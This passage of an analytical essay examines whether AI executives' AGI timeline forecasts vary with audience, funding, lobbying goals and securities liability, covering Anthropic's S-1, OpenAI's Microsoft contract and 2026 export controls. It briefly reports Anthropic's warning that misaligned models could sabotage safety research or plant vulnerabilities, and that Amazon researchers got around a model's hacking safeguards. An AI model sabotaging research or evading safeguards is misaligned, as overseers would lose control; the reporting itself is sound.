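Anthropic used the forecast to support a long list of requests. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests models, and to build the government's own capacity to judge models' security risks. It wanted tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that some countries could place without review, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million. Other requests included classified channels between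 AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, much wider use of AI by federal workers, and better economic data.

Anthropic's request for electricity depended most on when powerful AI would arrive. The company projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. That deadline makes little sense if powerful AI is 15 years away. Export controls and federal purchases could also help Anthropic, but it wrote that developers like itself should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.

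### What a comparison leaves hidden

Matching AGI forecasts to officials and investors are weak evidence of sincerity. Comparing two forecasts that a speaker makes at the same time can show whether she adjusted the date differently for each audience, but not whether she shifted it by the same amount for both. If an executive expects AGI in 2035 but tells both senators and investors that it will come in 2030, her forecasts match even though she has misled both groups by five years. Public forecasts are especially likely to match because investors read congressional testimony and reporters notice contradictions.

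Differing forecasts can also be sincere. Between Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 and his Bloomberg interview in January 2025, OpenAI built models that reasoned through problems step by step, which could have led him to expect AGI sooner. Comparing the two statements can't separate that from the effect of a new audience or a new president. Only statements made within days or weeks of each other come close to holding the evidence constant, and the table has few such pairs.

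Journalists and researchers tend to repeat a speaker's most striking remarks and leave out the qualifications. A senator who asks about jobs will also get a different answer from an interviewer who asks about superintelligence. A fairer test of whether executives change their forecasts for different audiences would be to ask each of them the same written question, with one definition of AGI and several dates, in front of each kind of audience.

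### When a false forecast is illegal

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which punishes unsworn witnesses for false statements, also covers letters to executive agencies and private conversations with their staff. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that the statement could have influenced an official decision and that the speaker knew both that it was false and that making it was unlawful.

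This law could cover both Anthropic's submission and a closed briefing at the Pentagon. But "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" would be almost impossible to prosecute, because it is false only if the writer thought there was no chance at all. Even the firmer "will be built during this Administration" would be a crime only if someone at Anthropic knew that the company didn't believe it. Selective emphasis carries even less legal risk. In *Bronston* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction because the witness's misleading answer was literally true. The justices put the burden on the questioner to press for a direct answer, and a legislator who hears that AGI "could" arrive soon would do well to press for one too.

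Companies face a much stricter rule when they first sell shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or misleading omission in the registration statement. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to prove that they read the statement. Directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they made a reasonable investigation.

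If Anthropic's shares had fallen from $83 to $50 and buyers had sued over an untrue statement, they could have claimed up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. On about $81 billion of shares, the maximum would have been more than $30 billion. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere forecast that proved wrong would not be enough to support such a claim.

Since 1995 a "safe harbor" has shielded established public companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A company can rely on it if it labels the forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. Investors have much less to check in a newcomer than in a listed company, which has a public record of results and past forecasts and analysts who follow it. The newcomer also has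 a strong reason to inflate its price on the day of the offering.

Courts may still dismiss a claim over an IPO forecast if the forecast came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". That gives lawyers a reason to write long, detailed risk sections. Investors may also hear bolder forecasts after a listing than before, because the safe harbor excludes IPOs. A date for powerful AI in Anthropic's S-1 fell outside the safe harbor, but the same date on an earnings call in 2027 could fall inside it. A comparison of the two would therefore reflect the change in legal protection as well as any change in what Amodei believed.

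### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. The cover has a notice that the information is incomplete and may change, and section 11 applies to the final version, under which the shares went on sale in November. Anthropic expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and says that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, points out that the company promises an "age of miracles" alongside existential risks.

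"Rapidly" describes a pace without giving a date. ABC News and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quote passages on progress and risk, none of which contain a forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The date could still appear elsewhere in the filing, which runs to more than 300 pages. If Anthropic did drop it, the timing would have given its lawyers an obvious reason. The company filed just as the period it had forecast to the White House was beginning, so investors could soon have compared the forecast with the products on sale.

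Anthropic was more specific about AI's role in building AI. Nolan reports that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers don't intend, could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company as writing that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

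A week later, on November 2, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mainly to add its third-quarter results. It also used more urgent wording, writing among the risks that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. Meeting the definition would trigger additional measures.

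This is the closest thing to a short timeline in the quoted parts of the filing, and Anthropic had given other audiences different versions that year. In May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, three days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post on AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) reported that they also urged an industrywide pause in AI development. The post's timeline of AI research gives the date "20XX?" for "closing the loop", the stage at which agents build and train new models.

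Journalists thus got a probability and a year, the public got a question mark, and investors eventually got the word "imminently". But these statements were about different events. Research can speed up dramatically while people still make the important decisions, so Anthropic could, without contradiction, expect to reach its threshold immediately and expect an AI that trains its own successor two years later. Clark was also making a personal prediction, while the company was answerable for the S-1.

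Liability may have encouraged the stronger wording in November. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon and keeps quiet could be sued for the omission, but if it gives a warning and nothing happens, investors have little to sue over. For a company about to list, "may imminently meet" is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same words would be in a sales forecast. However, in a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue because the company had presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already materialized. If Anthropic had met its definition before the sale, writing "may" could have exposed it to a similar lawsuit.

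#### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that "concerns have been raised", both inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also reads "closing the loop" as its core business plan, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

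One objection is that lawyers write risk sections defensively, so they shouldn't be read as statements of belief. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Carpenter compares the prose to the work of defense attorneys in a class-action suit. Mowshowitz himself calls S-1s mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the important parts still deserve attention.

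Legal boilerplate explains the passive voice and some of the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. It doesn't explain why the section discusses human extinction, because the lawyers had no standard paragraph on that subject to copy. The section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes.

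Mowshowitz's point about the strength of the warning is better supported. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan notes, while a warning that AI "could" pose existential risks would read the same if the chance were one in a thousand. People who bought the shares could learn from that sentence that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to mention, but not how likely its chief executive thought it was. If Amodei's public number is sincere, the sentence understates his view of the danger. That doesn't show that it understates his timeline, because a person can expect powerful AI very soon and still think it fairly safe.

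The form also narrows what Anthropic would discuss, because securities law focuses on risks to investors and even extinction has to appear as a threat to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. For an official, the most useful pages may be those about government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks. The company thus recognizes, in a document with legal consequences, that its warnings to governments can harm it.

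The same comparison is not yet possible for OpenAI, which had not published its S-1 registration statement by early December. US rules require a company to publish this statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, so officials will be able to check Altman's forecasts against it before the sale.

### Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's declaration of AGI

For several years OpenAI also had a contract under which reaching AGI was worth money. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, except anything that qualified as AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its 2018 charter.

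A declaration of AGI would therefore have ended the rights of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to OpenAI's best technology. That gave OpenAI an incentive to define AGI broadly and to suggest that it was close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Microsoft's rights were worth $10 billion a year until AGI arrived. Microsoft would value them at $30 billion if it expected AGI in three years, and at $100 billion if it expected AGI in ten. The sooner Microsoft expected to lose the rights, the more it would concede to extend them. A forecast that Altman gave to a newspaper or a Senate committee could thus affect OpenAI's private negotiations with Microsoft.

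Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could benefit more safely from saying AGI was close than from saying it had achieved AGI. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and actually declaring AGI would have started a fight between them. Elon Musk also argued in an early 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license, so any casual claim by an OpenAI executive to have built AGI could become evidence in court.

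Microsoft had the opposite interest and secured some protection. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a second test, under which OpenAI needed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money, so this made an early declaration much harder. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested judging AI by whether it sped up economic growth. His skepticism may have been sincere, but it also served Microsoft's interests, so officials couldn't rely on the company for an unbiased second opinion on OpenAI's forecasts.

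OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI had less to gain from declaring AGI and no longer had the final decision.

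In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technological progress. OpenAI could no longer reduce those payments by declaring AGI. Officials therefore have more reason to suspect this motive in Altman's statements about AGI before October 2025 than in those he has made since April 2026.

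## Cases in which a short timeline came with a request

### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 that Altman told US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things," according to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman made the claim at several meetings. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

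Altman described a Chinese program without forecasting a date for AGI. If the program existed, it already had money, buildings and staff, which intelligence agencies know how to look for. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they looked and found no evidence of it, and that one official told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." The claim still implied a rough timeline, because governments don't start crash programs for technology they expect in 50 years. An official who believed Altman would also have concluded that Beijing thought AGI was within reach.

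China's State Council did publish a plan that July to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to *China's Advanced AI Research* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The plan was public and covered AI in general. Altman may have heard talk of it and exaggerated what he heard. He had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in May 2015, when he emailed Musk that "we need a Manhattan project" for AI, Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, though at that time he meant a project of his own.

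Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way". Mowshowitz gives this no weight and says the claim was false however Altman worded it. Altman's reply leaves open the possibility that he said something similar. But the account relies on people's memories of meetings almost nine years earlier, and it can't show whether Altman made the program up or believed a rumor that happened to suit him. In either case, the officials sensibly asked for evidence and then checked for themselves. OpenAI eventually got its billions from Microsoft and other private investors.

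The *New Yorker* also reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed using rivalry between countries to raise money. Under what staff called the "countries plan", OpenAI would have played world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, recalled that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI. The company would have created this dilemma itself, whereas in the RAND model the dilemma arises from AGI's value to countries.

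Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* quotes a reply in which the company described discussions of how to "encourage cooperation between nations". Clark now works for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but the reporters also cite documents from the time.

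### The race argument in OpenAI's letters

China's 2030 goal appeared again in March 2025, in OpenAI's response to the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the American AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI neither defined AGI in the letter nor said when it would arrive. The only year in the sentence is the date of China's goal, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the date of AGI.

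Anthropic, by contrast, gave the same office a date and a definition. OpenAI's statement was vaguer and came with a longer list of commercial requests, most of which the company would have welcomed just as much if AGI were decades away.

| What OpenAI asked for | Its argument | Would it want this if AGI were decades away? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state laws on the safety of advanced models, for companies that join a voluntary federal program | States had 781 AI bills pending, which are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones | Yes, because compliance costs money now |
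| A right to train on copyrighted works as "fair use" | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Yes, because publishers were already suing it over existing models |
| Federal guarantees, purchase commitments, tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that China backs | Yes, but it could build more slowly |
| Faster permits and a national law on power lines | A transmission line can take ten years or more | Yes, and a line that took ten years would arrive too late for AGI in 2029 |
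| Quicker security clearances, and custom models for national security agencies | The government is slow to adopt AI | Yes, because the government is a customer |

The press noticed the pattern at once, and Meyer (2025) put it in the headline *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Lehane made the strongest claim about copyright, writing that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". He was making a prediction about the whole industry, and his company had perhaps the most to lose in the copyright cases. He supported the prediction with an argument about Chinese access to data but did not estimate how much the data mattered.

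If AGI is near, a state legislature has more reason to pass safety rules and less time to do it, so a short timeline doesn't by itself support what OpenAI asked for. OpenAI's argument also needs the premise that China would win if American companies had to comply with such rules. Anthropic also expected powerful AI soon and worried about China, but it asked the government to build up its own ability to test models.

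Lehane offered technical reasons to expect rapid progress. One was that the time AI needs to beat people on a new test had fallen from 20 years to one or two. Another was that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. This second rule complicates a request for money, because each step up in intelligence costs more than the last. If a model that uses $1 billion of resources scores 9 on such a scale, $10 billion buys a 10 and $100 billion buys an 11. The first step costs $9 billion and the second costs $90 billion, so the second must be worth ten times as much to be an equally good investment. OpenAI added that the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially. The case for very large spending depends on this claim, which OpenAI introduced with "we believe" and did not support with figures.

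The letter's discussion of China has a similar weakness. Lehane wrote that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was "at best on par" with several American models, but also that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Both can be true, but a company asking for public help has an incentive to describe its rival as close enough to alarm officials, yet far enough behind that the help might work.

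Whether China was racing to AGI is in dispute. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), which reproduces part of OpenAI's letter, calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and says that it is American companies that are racing. The title is too broad if it covers every Chinese company, because DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's aim. It is more defensible as a claim about the Chinese state, because the 2030 target that OpenAI repeatedly cited is for AI as a whole, and a government could meet it by putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals.

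NonZero Newsletter proposes testing whether such alarm serves lobbying by checking whether the companies that play up the Chinese threat most also lobby hardest for what it would justify. But an executive who sincerely feared China would do both as well. A more telling test would be whether companies also support measures that the threat would justify but that go against their own interests. If China's access to data and talent is an emergency, a sincere company should support some measures that cost it money, such as protection against the theft of its own models.

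OpenAI wrote to the same White House office again in October 2025. This time Lehane (2025) based the case on electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked the government to set a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers of industrial supplies. The credit was 35 percent for new chip plants, so on the same terms data-center owners would receive $35 billion for each $100 billion of eligible spending. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion over three years, though not all of it would necessarily qualify. To show how the public would benefit, Lehane cited OpenAI's own internal estimate that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic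 growth over three years.

The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked the White House whether it planned to prop up AI companies. She noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three dollars for each dollar it took in. OpenAI's finance chief had recently suggested a federal "backstop" for data centers, then said the word had "muddied the point". Altman denied wanting a bailout. Warren overstated one detail by describing the loan guarantees in the October letter, which were for suppliers, as support for OpenAI's own data centers. The March letter is better evidence for her claim, because in it OpenAI had endorsed government guarantees, tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure itself.

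### Chipmakers and developers on export controls

AI developers and Nvidia, their main supplier, have conflicting interests in export controls. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the government to keep and possibly extend strict controls on chips for China, but to remove limits on how much computing power trusted countries could buy. Anthropic also wanted tighter limits on China, and it wanted to reduce the size of order that some other countries could place without review. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, opposed broad controls. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called the controls a failure.

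Each position suits the company that holds it. Nvidia loses sales in every country it can't supply. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so it loses little from export limits there and gains if Chinese competitors have to use worse chips. It also gains from freer exports elsewhere. Marantz told WNYC Studios that OpenAI was building a data center in the United Arab Emirates that would use about as much electricity as Miami, and exporting American chips there requires the US government's permission. One of OpenAI's requests, for a coordinated ban on chips from China's Huawei, would have suited Nvidia too.

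How much Nvidia and American AI developers each stand to gain or lose from a ban on chip sales to China depends on whether chips are scarce. If Nvidia can make 100 chips, and American companies would buy all 100 while Chinese companies would buy 20, the ban costs Nvidia almost nothing for the moment and may leave American developers with 20 chips they would otherwise have lost. If Nvidia can make 150 chips and demand is the same, it loses 20 sales, and the developers get no extra chips but still benefit because the ban slows their Chinese rivals. An official who wants to predict how hard a company will push should therefore check chip orders before considering the company's speeches.

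The two sides don't disagree much about timing. In March 2024 Huang said that AI could pass any human test within five years. He does, however, play down the danger. At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in September 2026, he warned against fear-driven messages and said the worst outcome would be "that you are left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That message would encourage any government to buy chips. A chipmaker does best if officials think that AI will soon be very useful but is safe to sell almost anywhere, whereas a developer asking for controls needs them to think it will be so decisive that a rival must not have it.

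Nvidia and OpenAI could both be wrong about what AGI would do for the country that gets it first, and each would profit from its own error, so an official can't find the truth about export controls by taking a position midway between theirs. Their statements are more useful as evidence when they go against the company's own interests. For instance, if Nvidia conceded that Huawei's chips were far behind, that would suggest that the controls were working.

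### Altman's reversal on licensing

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AGI "may take a long time". At the same hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license from a company that broke safety standards. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Both policies would give the government a veto, though a license covers a developer and prior approval covers each product.

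Critics saw the 2023 proposal as an attempt to use regulation to keep out competitors. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and few competitors had anything comparable, so an agency that set its standards around GPT-4 would have suited OpenAI. Yet in the same month as the proposal, Altman and his co-founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits. That exemption would have spared most startups and left the burden on well-funded challengers close to the frontier. The rules would then have kept out fewer competitors, but still those OpenAI had most reason to fear.

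If Altman proposed licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors, that could also explain why he changed his mind. An American license would not have bound DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download. Once a foreign company could undercut OpenAI without needing a license, the requirement would have been mostly a burden to OpenAI.

OpenAI's response to specific bills is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out smaller competitors. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which set safety requirements for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Much like the threshold Altman had recommended, the bill would have covered OpenAI and a few other rich companies but not startups. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. After the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI's March 2025 letter cited it as an example of the laws it wanted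 Congress to override, and proposed a federal program that companies could decline to join. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the *New Yorker* article, OpenAI repeatedly lobbied in private against bills that resembled what Altman had called for in public. A company that wanted protection from competitors should have liked something in at least one of these bills. OpenAI's record looks more like that of a company that supports the idea of regulation but opposes specific proposals.

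A political explanation fits the timing best. Officials from the Biden administration told Farrow and Marantz that Altman often came to the White House, urged them to regulate more heavily, and complained that Biden's executive order on AI didn't go far enough. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. Supporting licenses did little to hurt Altman's relations with the Biden administration, but it would have annoyed Trump's officials, from whom he wanted power lines and permits. Farrow thinks Altman tends to tell people that he wants what they want. In Farrow's paraphrase, Altman says that he has had to adapt to changing circumstances and that people's views evolve.

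Altman's views may well have changed. His timeline had shortened by January 2025, when he expected AGI within four years. But if he had wanted licenses because AGI would be dangerous, a nearer date should have made him want them more. A sincere change of mind would explain the reversal only if he had come to think that AGI was less dangerous, that China was more dangerous, or that the government would handle licensing badly. There is some sign that he had become less worried about AGI. His June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, was far more cheerful than his writing of 2015, when he had warned that a superhuman machine could wipe people out through indifference. But the post came a month after he had called prior approval disastrous, so we can't tell from it whether he became less worried before or after he took the more convenient position on licensing.

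Later events give the political reading more support. In July 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with the Trump administration before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models, Fortune (2026) reported. He didn't say what the changes were. This process was close to the prior approval he had denounced 14 months earlier, yet he described it warmly. He may have had little choice, and models had also become much more capable, so a sincere person could have changed position in the same way. Either way, an official can't treat a company's support for regulation in one year as a sign of how it will behave in the next.

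### Funding rounds and forecasts

People who distrust AGI timelines often point to the money developers want from investors, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest academic version of this argument. Ordinary product hype collapses if it doesn't pay off quickly. What Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some undefined point, so nobody can yet show that the promise is false, and investors can keep paying for years. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI means, what it is for, when it will come and how it could earn a profit. Entrepreneurs and investors fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that borrow the authority of science. In his account, venture capital both depends on these stories and pays for more of them.

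In one sentence directly about forecasts, Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures, and the need to maintain leadership". The paper is theoretical, as he says. He relies on a handful of forecasts from between 2011 and 2025 for dates, and on two OpenAI deals for funding: Microsoft's $10 billion in January 2023 and the $40 billion round of spring 2025. He doesn't explain how he chose the statements or compare their timing with that of the deals. He also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023, although the date he gives for the letter, March 22, is eight weeks before the hearing.

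His theory is hard to test because it can explain both near dates, which create urgency, and distant ones, which let the speaker avoid being held to account. It explains well how a promise as vague as "AGI will benefit humanity" can survive many disappointments. It explains less well why Anthropic would tell the White House to expect powerful AI as soon as late 2026, a date close enough that everyone could check the prediction.

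A longer list of deals allows at least a crude check of the sentence about funding cycles.

| Company | Funding | A forecast from the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $450 million, May 2023 | April 2023: the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 may be too far ahead to catch |
| Anthropic | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, September 2023 | August 2023: AI that resembles a well-educated person in conversation, in two or three years |
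| OpenAI | $6.6 billion, October 2, 2024 | September 23, 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Anthropic | $4 billion more from Amazon, November 2024 | October 2024: powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later |
| Anthropic | $3.5 billion, March 3, 2025 | February 2025: powerful AI possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion, March 31, 2025 | January 2025: AGI probably by January 2029 |
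| Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025 | March 2025: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 | January 2026: powerful AI perhaps one or two years away, or much further |
| OpenAI | $122 billion, early 2026 | October 2025: a goal of automating the work of an AI researcher by March 2028 |

Bold forecasts have come before deals, some by only days or weeks, but these companies raise money so often that this would happen by chance. About 33 months passed between Anthropic's deals of May 2023 and February 2026, and 15 of those months fell within three months before one of the five later deals in the table. A forecast made on a random day in that period would therefore have had an almost even chance of seeming timed to a deal. Counting the smaller deals that the table omits would raise that chance.

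Anthropic's earliest date for powerful AI moved about a year later between October 2024 and January 2026, while its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Investors were evidently paying for something other than a nearer date, such as revenue, which was growing very fast. The strongest link between a forecast and money is the oldest, from April 2023, when the forecast appeared in Anthropic's pitch deck. Its inclusion shows that Anthropic thought the forecast would help sell shares, but it can't show whether Anthropic believed it.

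OpenAI's forecasts are harder to compare because Altman kept changing what he was forecasting. In September 2024, he used "a few thousand days" to refer to superintelligence; 3,000 days from then would end in late 2032. The forecast he made in January 2025 was about AGI, and his goal for 2028 is about AI research. His date for AGI moved much nearer between 2023 and 2025, but he raised a lot of money both before and after that change.

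On January 20, 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI announced the $40 billion round, Altman publicly lowered expectations about the company's progress. After press reports of a coming breakthrough and of a closed-door briefing he was to give Trump administration officials, he posted that "twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month (Fortune, 2025). Fortune was unimpressed, given how much hype surrounded the company. The post corrected only the wildest rumors and left his date of 2029 unchanged, so he risked little by posting it. Still, it is a small piece of evidence against the idea that he always raised expectations before a deal.

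Technical progress could explain the whole pattern even if no strategy was involved. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned step by step, on September 12, 2024. Altman's "few thousand days" forecast followed on September 23, and the funding came on October 2. In December the company announced o3, which did far better on hard mathematics, and Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 appeared two weeks later. A strong new model gives an honest forecaster a reason to expect AGI sooner and investors a reason to pay more, so short forecasts and large investments will occur together even if neither influences the other.

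Outsiders' forecasts could help to show how much of a change in an executive's timeline reflects progress in AI. If an executive's predicted date moved two years closer in the months before a deal, and the dates of forecasters with nothing to sell moved 18 months closer over the same period, progress would account for most of the shift, leaving six months to explain. The comparison would have to use the date when negotiations began, which companies seldom disclose, and each person would have to forecast the same thing throughout. Altman often changes what he is forecasting, which makes the comparison nearly impossible for OpenAI.

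In September 2026 he gave mixed signals within a few days. At a preview for important customers, he said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, would invent things that mattered, "a very AGI-like thing", Axios (2026) reported. He also said he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would determine the pace of OpenAI's releases from then on. The first remark might have helped OpenAI's funding round that autumn, while the second gave investors a reason to pay less. Investors eventually valued OpenAI at less than it had sought.

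Google DeepMind is a rough comparison because it has no funding rounds of its own. Hassabis's forecasts have been steadier, as one would expect if fundraising influenced developers' timelines. But Amodei's date for powerful AI stayed nearly as steady through several funding rounds, and Hassabis may simply be more cautious.

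## Cases in which developers had reason to play timelines down

A company that persuades investors that AGI is near may also persuade the government and the public, and so invite licensing, a pause, state control or a backlash over jobs. A pause in training would leave computing power idle while the company still had to pay for it. If Anthropic's $518 billion of commitments fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week. The government can also use export controls against a developer's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

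### The June 2026 export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous for general release. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to block those skills. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary.

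The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter that followed at 5:21 p.m. required government approval before Anthropic let any foreign national use Fable 5 or the newest Mythos model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

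Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Others saw it as political punishment. The administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan report that security officials had also lost trust in the company after it gave more foreign organizations access to Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

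The two sides describe the final hours differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no warning that it considered Fable a threat. A White House official told Politico that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the privacy association IAPP. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

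A feud alone doesn't explain the government's pressure on OpenAI two weeks later, because OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. Under that pressure, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of organizations that officials had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published that day by the Foundation for American Innovation, called the new system a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, later reached the same conclusion.

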